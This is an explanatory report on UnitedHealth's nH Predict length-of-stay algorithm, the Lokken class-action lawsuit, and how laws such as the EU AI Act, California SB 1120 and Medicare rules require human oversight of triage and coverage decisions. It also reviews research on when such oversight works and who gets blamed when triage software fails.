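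A forecast of how long patients stay is a poor guide to how long they should stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, discussed this with STAT, the health news outlet that investigated naviHealth. According to Futurism, he told STAT that "length of stay is not some biological variable". Some people leave because they can't pay or because their insurance is bad. If many past patients left on day 17 because their money ran out, a tool could accurately forecast a 17-day stay for the next patient, even if that patient needs 24 days.

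### Who decides on coverage

About 2,000 naviHealth nurses and therapists, most of them care coordinators, review stays for the insurer. They can approve care but not deny it. If they cannot establish that a patient meets Medicare's criteria, they refer the case to one of naviHealth's roughly 122 medical directors, physicians who can refuse or end coverage.

Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, declared under penalty of perjury that the company does not use nH Predict to deny care. She said coordinators use it to help set the date on which they will review whether a patient still qualifies, though they make the final decision on the date. She also said that until May 2023, staff who referred an admission request to a medical director also ran an nH Predict report. UnitedHealth Group adds in its brief that medical directors never relied on the tool to deny such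 requests, but that claim does not appear in the paragraph of Druga's declaration that the brief cites.

A tool can therefore influence coverage without deciding it. A review on day 17 gives the insurer a chance to end coverage that day, and the coordinator's choice to approve or refer determines which patients a physician considers.

### What staff were told

In 2021, employees complained internally that senior staff were rejecting their attempts to bypass the algorithm and pay for longer stays, according to STAT (2023). Some of the patients still needed daily infusions to treat infections.

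NaviHealth then required case managers to keep stays within 3 per cent of the days the algorithm projected, and later within 1 per cent, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). Futurism dates the first target to 2022 and the second to 2023. STAT's summary of its findings, in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, describes the 1 per cent figure as an overall target and reports that employees who did not stay close to the forecasts could lose their jobs.

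For a single patient with a forecast of 17 days, 1 per cent is about four hours. A target for a coordinator's whole caseload allows more days, but one patient's longer stay can then create pressure to shorten others. Suppose a coordinator has 20 patients with forecasts of 17 days each, or 340 days in total. A 3 per cent margin is 10.2 days, and a 1 per cent margin is 3.4. If one patient develops an infection and needs another week, the coordinator stays within the first margin but exceeds the second by 3.6 days. To meet the 1 per cent target, the coordinator would have to shorten the other 19 patients' stays by a total of 3.6 days, even though their needs have not changed.

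The physician reviewers were supposed to provide an independent check, but the Association of Health Care Journalists reports that they deferred to the algorithm when employees argued for more time. Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters behind the series, obtained the records of one patient insured by Security Health Plan, another naviHealth customer. The algorithm had forecast a stay of 16.6 days. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited that forecast in arguing that she had recovered enough for coverage to end. The physician had therefore seen the forecast, but might have reached the same conclusion without it.

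The main claims about nH Predict have different kinds of support.

| Claim | Basis | UnitedHealth's position |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinators use nH Predict to help set review dates | Company's sworn declaration | Accepts this, and says coordinators make the final choice |
| Staff ran forecasts when referring admission requests to physicians | Company's sworn declaration | Accepts this, and says the practice ended in May 2023 |
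| Managers set targets of 3 and then 1 per cent | STAT's reporting on internal documents | Told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide |
| Staff who missed the target risked dismissal | STAT's reporting on employees' accounts | Says medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they denied |
| The tool replaced physicians' judgement | Allegation in a lawsuit | Denies it |

The company's statement about pay largely does not address the reported pressure on coordinators. It covers medical directors and denials, but the reported targets applied to case managers and lengths of stay.

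### What the Senate investigation adds

The Senate subcommittee obtained more than 280,000 pages from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. It found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9 per cent of requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3 per cent in 2021 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities, the refusal rate was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019.

These figures do not show that the targets changed decisions. They cover prior authorization, in which the insurer decides before a patient is admitted whether to pay, while the targets concerned how long patients stayed. Much of the rise also came before the reported targets. UnitedHealthcare was introducing other automated tools at the time, and Medicare had temporarily relaxed some admission rules because of the pandemic. The subcommittee's staff called the data troubling regardless of whether technology or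 human discretion was behind the decisions.

An internal presentation from January 2022 bears on the company's description of nH Predict as a guide. In its sample case, a coordinator ran the tool while the patient was still in hospital, "to determine optimal" placement after discharge. The tool has a larger role in this example than planning a patient's return home, though a sample case does not prove that staff always worked this way.

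### The lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, writes that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that the family then paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died. His estate and other patients or their families sued in November 2023, seeking to represent everyone who lost benefits because of nH Predict.

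In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare had told members in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and physicians would make decisions about their care, and the remaining question is whether they did.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce records of evaluation, pay and discipline for coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. UnitedHealth had resisted releasing performance measures for coordinators, arguing that coordinators cannot deny care. Elkins also ordered it to produce documents on the purpose of nH Predict and on its review by the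 company's internal AI board, but not the tool's source code or data. She did not decide whether the company used nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

The case is far from a verdict. Under Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs had until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and the case was to be ready for trial in December 2027. On 1 September, Elkins extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and asked both sides to propose further extensions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). She also let the company amend its defence, over the plaintiffs' objection in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the amendment was more than a year late. Three days later, in its *Second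 Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denied nearly all the allegations and noted that the court had not certified a class.

Even a verdict may not settle how the tool affected care. The company could win because physicians made every denial, even if the forecasts influenced them, and the plaintiffs could win because physicians did not really decide, even if some denials were medically correct.

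### Why a 90 per cent reversal rate is not an error rate

News stories and social media posts often say that nH Predict has an error rate of 90 per cent, a figure alleged in the lawsuit. Potter explains that it is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed.

Suppose an insurer makes 100,000 coverage decisions, approving 90,000 and denying 10,000. If 0.2 per cent of the denied patients appeal and 90 per cent of those 20 appeals succeed, the insurer reverses 18 denials. Nobody re-examines the other 9,980 denials. The table shows two invented situations that would produce the same 18 reversals, assuming appeals always reach the right answer.

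| | Few wrong denials | Many wrong denials |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 500 | 6,000 |
| Appeals against wrong denials | 18 | 18 |
| Right denials | 9,500 | 4,000 |
| Appeals against right denials | 2 | 2 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 90% | 90% |
| **Share of denials that were wrong** | **5%** | **60%** |
| **Wrong denials as a share of all decisions** | **0.5%** | **6%** |

The difference lies in who appeals. If wrongly denied patients are *k* times as likely to appeal as rightly denied ones, a 90 per cent success rate means that the share of wrong denials is

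9 ÷ (9 + *k*).

When *k* is 1, the two groups are equally likely to appeal and 90 per cent of denials are wrong, but when *k* is 9, only half are. People with strong cases probably appeal more often, which would put the true share of wrong denials below 90 per cent. However, the sickest and most confused patients may be the least able to appeal, which would raise it.

If the allegation is true, the reversal rate is still a warning sign. For only 5 per cent of all denials to be wrong, wrongly denied patients would have to be 171 times as likely to appeal as correctly denied patients.

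Appeals also provide no evidence of mistaken approvals, since nobody appeals an approval. A reversal does not necessarily mean the forecast was wrong. The physician may have ignored it, or the appeal may have included records the physician never saw.

Figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers are less extreme. According to Potter, they denied 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12 per cent of the denials and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals. Insurers therefore reversed roughly 10 per cent of all denials, or 0.6 per cent of all decisions. If the appeals were decided correctly, at least roughly 10 per cent of denials were wrong, and the full total depends on how many of the unchallenged 88 per cent were also wrong.

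The Senate subcommittee found that a UnitedHealthcare working group met in December 2022 to explore using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to correct doubtful denials early, or to identify denials it could leave in place with little risk of a successful appeal.

### Answering for the match or for the patient

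Suppose a patient has reached the last day of the forecast. The coordinator can either override the forecast by approving more days or refer the case to a physician. For simplicity, we assume that the physician always ends coverage.

Suppose an unneeded extra week does 1 unit of harm, by wasting money and keeping someone from going home, while ending care too early does 4. If *q* is the chance that the patient still needs care, the expected harm is 4*q* from ending coverage and 1 − *q* from extending it, so extending is better whenever *q* is above 0.20. A coordinator who is held equally accountable for both kinds of harm has a reason to use that threshold.

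Now suppose the coordinator also expects a penalty of *t* units for departing from the forecast. Extending is then worthwhile for the coordinator only if

4*q* > (1 − *q*) + *t*, or *q* > (1 + *t*) ÷ 5.

| Penalty for departing from the forecast | Coordinator extends care if the chance of need is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 4 | 100%, so never |

With a penalty of 2, the coordinator refers a patient with a 50% chance of still needing care, even though extending the stay would do much less expected harm. With a penalty of 4, the coordinator refers even a patient who certainly needs to stay. The table also assumes that the coordinator gives full weight to harm to the patient. If nobody asks about that harm, a smaller penalty could have the same effect.

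Managers could easily mistake closer agreement with the forecast for an improvement. Suppose 100 patients reach their forecast date and 30 still need care. Without a target for following the forecast, the coordinator would extend care for 24 of those 30 and for 14 of the 70 who could leave. Of these 100 decisions, 80 are right and 62 match the forecast. If the target stops all overrides, all 100 decisions match the forecast, but only 70 are right. The number of patients who lose care they need rises from 6 to 30.

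A target could improve decisions if the coordinators' own judgement were worse. A coordinator who found it hard to refuse anyone might extend care for all 30 patients who needed it and for 60 of the 70 who did not, and so be right in only 40 of 100 cases. UnitedHealth notes in its brief that Medicare's administrators regard such reviews as a way to reduce inappropriate care. But a target for matching the forecast penalises good and bad overrides alike, so it helps only when the bad ones do more harm than the good ones prevent.

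Holding coordinators to the predicted length of stay conflicts with the conditions under which Lerner and Tetlock expected accountability to encourage careful thought. The coordinator knows from the forecast which answer the employer prefers, and the employer checks whether the stay matched, not how the coordinator reached the decision.

A reviewer who was accountable for patients' outcomes would have a reason to override a forecast that looked wrong. The employer might count falls, returns to hospital and deaths in the month after coverage ends. It would also have to count days of unneeded care, because a reviewer judged only on bad outcomes could approve every request. Outcomes depend partly on luck, so comparing reviewers fairly would require many patients and an adjustment for how ill they were.

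An insurer is better placed than a charge nurse to learn from outcomes, because it usually receives the bill when a patient returns to hospital. But it could still mistake a harmful refusal for a harmless one if a family like Lokken's pays for the refused care and that care keeps the patient out of hospital.

### How to tell whether targets changed decisions

If coverage ends on the date nH Predict forecasts, many patients will leave then because they cannot afford to stay, and the forecast will come true. Close agreement between forecasts and actual stays would therefore not show that the tool was accurate. Agreement alone would not prove that the targets worked either, because coordinators also used the tool to schedule reviews.

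Comparing stays before and after each change in the target would be a better test. If targets changed decisions, the share of stays ending very close to the forecast should have jumped when the 3 per cent target began and again when it narrowed to 1 per cent. In the same nursing facilities, that share should not have jumped among patients whose insurers did not use naviHealth. If the targets removed only unneeded days, returns to hospital should not have risen among naviHealth's patients relative to the others.

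Internal records could show how any change happened. Coordinators' messages asking for more days, and managers' replies, would show whether staff gave up overrides they believed were right. Disciplinary records may help less than the plaintiffs hope. Julie Karger, a personnel director at UnitedHealth, declared that the files generally leave out managers' notes and may record a dismissal only as "voluntary" or "involuntary".

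Independent clinicians could estimate how many denials were wrong by reviewing a random sample of cases without seeing the forecasts or the original decisions. UnitedHealth's lawyers say they offered the plaintiffs records for a random sample of the proposed class and received no reply. Reviewing such a sample could replace the 90 per cent figure with an estimate that covers patients who never appealed. But the sample would include only people who lost benefits, so measuring mistakes across all decisions would also require a sample of approvals.

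## Laws that require a human to oversee triage and coverage decisions

The central issue in the Lokken case is whether people or software made the decisions. Several laws now require a human to make or oversee triage and coverage decisions. These laws differ in what the person must know, what power they must have, and whether anyone checks their work.

### Why emergency triage is high-risk in Europe

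The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can qualify if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU safety law covers and that needs an independent assessment, as much medical software does. A system can also qualify if it serves one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems for triaging emergency patients because, according to the Act's preamble, they make decisions in situations critical to people's lives and health.

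The law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) notes that the EU's draft guidelines class software as high-risk even if it only ranks emergency patients and makes no clinical assessment. Software that manages appointments or transcribes emergency calls is exempt. Having a clinician review the output does not change a system's class, because human oversight is itself a requirement for high-risk systems.

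Article 14, the Act's rule on human oversight, does not seem to apply to most insurers' coverage tools. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but the law firm William Fry notes that the draft guidelines leave out systems used only for managing claims. A private European insurer could therefore probably use a forecast like nH Predict to review claims without being subject to Article 14.

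Public programmes face a stricter rule, because Annex III also covers systems that evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public services, including health care. The European Commission gives the example of software that determines who may have a preventive screening. Software that only identifies people who need preventive care is exempt, as long as its output does not affect who gets access.

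### The five duties in Article 14

The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* mainly addresses providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems. They must supply each system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults. A triage nurse might need to know that the software tends to overrate the urgency of small children with a fast pulse.
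- Remain aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly. The nurse should know whether "level 2" reflects a risk of dying or only a high chance of admission.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in its operation or stop it safely, for example if it starts attaching one patient's blood pressure to another patient's record.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. When Skitka's students had the bias explained to them, they made fewer commission errors but no fewer omission errors. Article 14 also does not specify whether the nurse should form an opinion before seeing the software's triage level, although the order can affect how readily people accept advice.

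The Act is stricter about software that identifies people remotely from their face or another biometric feature. Two competent people must usually confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Although a triage mistake can be fatal, the Act does not require a second person to confirm a triage level.

Article 26 requires hospitals themselves to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, weakened a related duty. Employers formerly had to ensure that staff who use AI understood it well enough, but now they need only take measures to support that understanding.

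### When the European duties begin

The Digital Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including triage systems that are not medical devices, and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices.

The date is less certain for triage software that is also a medical device. Osborne Clarke reads the draft guidelines as applying both routes, in which case the earlier date, December 2027, would apply. However, *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes a passage that classes triage systems meeting the conditions for devices as high-risk under the product route, so a vendor might argue for August 2028. The draft is not binding, and a hospital would be safer planning for December 2027. The Commission has also proposed moving the requirements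 for medical AI into the ordinary approval process for devices, which could change the date again.

The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If a private hospital installs triage software in early 2027 and never significantly changes it, Article 14 might never apply to that software.

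### American rules on refusing coverage

California's SB 1120 allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, to decide whether care is medically necessary. The law has applied since January 2025 to health plans and insurers that the state regulates. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. It must draw on the patient's own clinical information and may not base its output solely on data about a group. State regulators can inspect the tool, and insurers must periodically review its performance.

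Federal rules for Medicare Advantage have imposed similar duties since January 2024. Insurers must base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. Before an insurer refuses care on medical grounds, a physician or other health professional with relevant expertise must review the case. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told insurers they could use an algorithm to predict a patient's length of stay but could not end post-acute care based on that prediction alone. CMS proposed further safeguards for AI later that year but left them out of the rule it issued in April 2025. California's law adds little for these patients because federal law overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage plans.

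In January 2026 CMS brought AI-assisted review to traditional Medicare through a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The pilot covers selected services, such as skin substitutes and arthroscopy for arthritic knees, in six states, and CMS planned to run it through 2031. Providers can ask for approval in advance or have their claims reviewed before payment. Private companies use AI to help screen the requests, but a licensed clinician must make any decision against payment. That clinician works for the company, which earns more when requests are turned down because it receives a share of the spending it prevents, adjusted for the quality of its work.

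### The FDA and software that clinicians can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates decision-support software only if it is a medical device. Under a 2016 law, such software is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must

- not analyse medical images or signals,
- display or analyse medical information,
- support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and
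- let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them.

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific recommendation, rather than a list of options, generally counted as a device. Under the revised guidance of January 2026, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

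In Europe, high-risk software must have human oversight, and adding a reviewer does not reduce the vendor's obligations, whereas in the United States, a clinician's ability to check the software can exempt it from device regulation altogether. The US condition is that clinicians can review the basis for the software's recommendation, but nobody has to show that they do. A triage nurse with three minutes may read the software's short explanation without being able to judge whether it justifies the triage level.

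| Rule | Status | Who must decide | On what information | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies to triage from 2 December 2027, with some doubt about medical devices | Nobody specified, but a person must be able to override the system | Enough to understand the system and interpret its output | Regulators, and an independent assessor for most medical devices |
| California SB 1120 | In force since January 2025 | A licensed physician or other competent professional | The patient's history and circumstances, and the treating clinician's recommendation | State regulators |
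| Medicare Advantage rules | In force since January 2024 | For refusals, a physician or other professional with relevant expertise | Coverage criteria, history, notes and physicians' recommendations | CMS, and outside reviewers when patients appeal |
| WISeR | Began in January 2026 | For refusals, a licensed clinician | Medicare's coverage criteria and the records submitted | CMS |
| FDA guidance | Revised in January 2026 | Nobody specified | The basis of the recommendation, if the clinician chooses to review it | The FDA, if the software is a device |

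### Four conditions for effective oversight

None of these rules defines effective oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argues that a person can do this only under four conditions.

1. Causal power means that the person can change the outcome. A stop button that does nothing gives them only a "pseudo-option", whereas an option that is merely unattractive still counts as real.
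2. Epistemic access means that the person knows enough about the risk and how to avert it.
3. Self-control means that the person can choose an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can destroy it, and so can work too dull to hold anyone's attention.
4. Fitting intentions means that the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

Sterz and colleagues argue that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. So a reviewer who does not meet all three is not fully responsible, regardless of what the reviewer has signed. The table applies the conditions to two hypothetical reviewers, a triage nurse and a physician who reviews coverage for an insurer.

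| Condition | Triage nurse | Insurance physician |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can change the level, though this helps little if no doctor is free | Can approve or refuse payment |
| Epistemic access | Can examine the patient, but may not know where the software tends to fail | Has the records and the forecast, but never meets the patient |
| Self-control | Has a few minutes per patient, perhaps at the end of a long shift | Has a long queue of cases and little time for each |
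| Fitting intentions | Wants the sickest seen first, but must write a report after every override | Wants a fair decision, but works for a company that saves money when coverage ends |

Article 14 covers these conditions unevenly. Sterz and colleagues match its duties on overriding and stopping the system to causal power and self-control, and its duties on understanding the system and its output to epistemic access. They find little in the Act that corresponds to fitting intentions, because the law deals with what people do rather than why they do it, though large fines give companies a reason to comply.

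This gap matters most for insurance. NaviHealth's coordinators could approve more days of care, but reportedly risked their jobs if stays differed too much from the forecast. Under Sterz and colleagues' definitions, the coordinators would still have had causal power, because extending care was a real option, even if an unattractive one. The pressure would have damaged their intentions instead, so a better override button would not have helped.

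Accountability, too, can strengthen or weaken human oversight. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who expect to explain themselves may seek more information and stay more attentive. But people who have to file a report only when they override the software may accept an output they believe is wrong because they cannot easily justify rejecting it. Both effects are hypotheses, though the override rule at the Taiwanese hospitals did give nurses an incentive to accept the software's output.

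### Whether oversight rules protect patients or the software

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He reviewed 41 policies and found that many allowed governments to use risky algorithms as long as a person supervised them or made the final decision. Experiments provide little evidence that people can reliably tell an algorithm's good outputs from its bad ones. If they cannot, the rule fails to protect anyone but still makes the algorithm look safe enough to use. When something goes wrong, the front-line worker gets the blame rather than the officials who chose the tool or the company that built it.

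Green proposes that before government agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then examine both arguments. The same reasoning applies to a hospital that buys triage software and relies on its nurses to catch the software's mistakes.

Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed, but think it is too early to dismiss oversight. They cite a study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) of staff who used a risk score to screen calls to an American child-welfare hotline. A technical fault made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when overriding a score required a supervisor's approval. They had information about the family besides the score, as a triage nurse has about the patient.

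Better design may also help. Sterz and colleagues describe software that offers a set of answers with a known chance, say 95 per cent, of including the right one. If a patient's set contains only level 4, the software assigns that level. If it contains levels 2 and 3, the nurse chooses between them. On certain tasks, people and software together were more accurate when people had to choose from such a set. In triage, though, the 95 per cent would be an average over all patients, so the set could omit the right level much more often for an unusual group. Nobody would check a patient whose set wrongly contained only level 4.

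Staffing and organisation are the focus of Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and warn that bad arrangements create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. They propose at least three layers of oversight:

- In real time, a nurse corrects the level of one patient.
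- At the systemic level, someone looks for patterns across many patients and has the software retrained or the work reorganised.
- For compliance, an officer makes sure that the hospital and the vendor meet their legal and contractual duties.

A nurse who sees one patient at a time cannot discover that the software underrates older women by half a level on average. Systemic oversight could reveal this, but only if overrides and outcomes reach someone with the authority to act on them. Adding overseers does not always help. In a hiring example, Gaube and colleagues found that two official overseers might each leave the checking to the other.

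Training staff only when the software arrives may not be enough. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI erodes the skills people need to oversee it. They recommend deliberate pauses in the software, training to recognise fatigue, staff rotation and practice to preserve professional skills. For example, a hospital might have nurses triage without software on some shifts. The argument mainly concerns AI agents that carry out many steps by themselves, and some of the evidence comes from programming and essay writing, so it is unknown how quickly triage skills would fade.

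Green and his critics agree that oversight often fails and that evidence should decide whether it works. They disagree about what to do while evidence is lacking. Green would keep the tool out of use until someone has shown that people can oversee it, while Sterz and colleagues would keep oversight as a safeguard and work out what makes it effective. For triage software, Green's position is stronger because a hospital can test oversight cheaply before patients depend on it. The hospital could give nurses simulated cases that include wrong recommendations, then count how many of those they correct and how many right recommendations they reject. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a system effectively, but the article does not expressly require a vendor to run such a test.

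### Who gets the blame when triage software fails

Green's prediction about blame now has some experimental support. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two online experiments with 780 people, who read about a triage system called Astra that wrongly gave a patient low priority. The patient died a preventable death. Participants rated the responsibility of Astra, a nurse, the hospital's IT staff (who had designed Astra) and its board (which had commissioned it).

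The first experiment, with 260 people, varied the nurse's role. The nurse had to authorise each decision, could step in when necessary, or had no part once the system was running. Whether the nurse had any role made a very large difference to ratings of the nurse (*d* above 1.39) and a smaller but substantial one to ratings of the IT staff and board (*d* above 0.73). The system's rating hardly changed. People rated a nurse who authorised every decision much the same as one who only stepped in when needed. A nurse watching an automated queue of 40 patients could therefore attract about as much blame for one mistake as a nurse who had personally approved the patient's triage level.

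In the second experiment, 520 people also learned whether the system met two standards of meaningful control. The system had to respond to the considerations that the people involved would find morally decisive, and its behaviour had to be traceable to at least one person who understood its abilities, limits and likely effects. When the system failed these standards, participants placed more blame on the IT staff and the board, but their rating of the nurse did not change significantly. The shift was fairly small, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3 per cent for the board.

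So people noticed the failures of those higher up but did not excuse the nurse because of them. They were members of the public judging an invented case, and a court or nursing regulator might look more closely at what the nurse could have known. Still, a law that puts a nurse in charge of bad software may expose the nurse to blame without giving the patient much protection.

### Accountability for the review or for the signature

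Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes how a required human review can become a formality as the number of decisions grows. Physicians at the insurer Cigna reportedly used a system that let them deny claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, one physician could deny 24,000 claims in an eight-hour day, compared with 48 claims reviewed at ten minutes each.

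If a law required only a physician's approval, a reviewer could spend 1.2 seconds on each case. California's law should prevent this because it requires reviewers to consider the patient's history and a colleague's recommendation, which nobody can do in that time. Of the five laws, it comes closest to creating accountability for the quality of a review. But a signature on a denial doesn't show whether the review was careful, so regulators would need to see how long reviewers spent and which records they opened. The Medicare Advantage rules have similar requirements, but outside scrutiny of a particular denial usually depends on an appeal, and most patients do not appeal.

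WISeR requires a clinician's decision and adjusts the companies' pay for quality, but it bases their pay mainly on the spending they prevent. How well it holds clinicians to account will depend on whether CMS examines enough refusals that companies lose money on careless ones. The FDA's guidance does not hold clinicians accountable for their review, since it concerns only what the software makes possible.

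Article 14 of the AI Act makes vendors responsible for ensuring that a nurse can understand and override the system, but leaves the quality of the nurse's actual review largely to the hospital. Article 86 covers most Annex III systems and lets people significantly affected by a decision based on one of them ask the organisation that made the decision to explain the system's role and the decision's main elements. If a patient waited too long, this request could be the first time anyone has had to explain why they accepted the triage level the software assigned.

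The value of that explanation depends on what the nurse recorded. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, on supervising AI agents, Lumbroso (2026) argues that a person can satisfy a rule that requires only approval without understanding anything. He proposes recording with every consequential choice the condition that would have changed it, in a form that someone else can test. A nurse might write, "Level 3 because oxygen is 97 per cent and she is speaking in full sentences; level 2 if it had been below 92." A reviewer can check those facts against the chart, and check whether the nurse assigned level 2 to the next patient whose oxygen was 90. Lumbroso supports the idea with examples from his own software projects, not a controlled trial. A crowded department does not have time to write such a note for every patient, but a hospital could ask for one on a random sample of patients.
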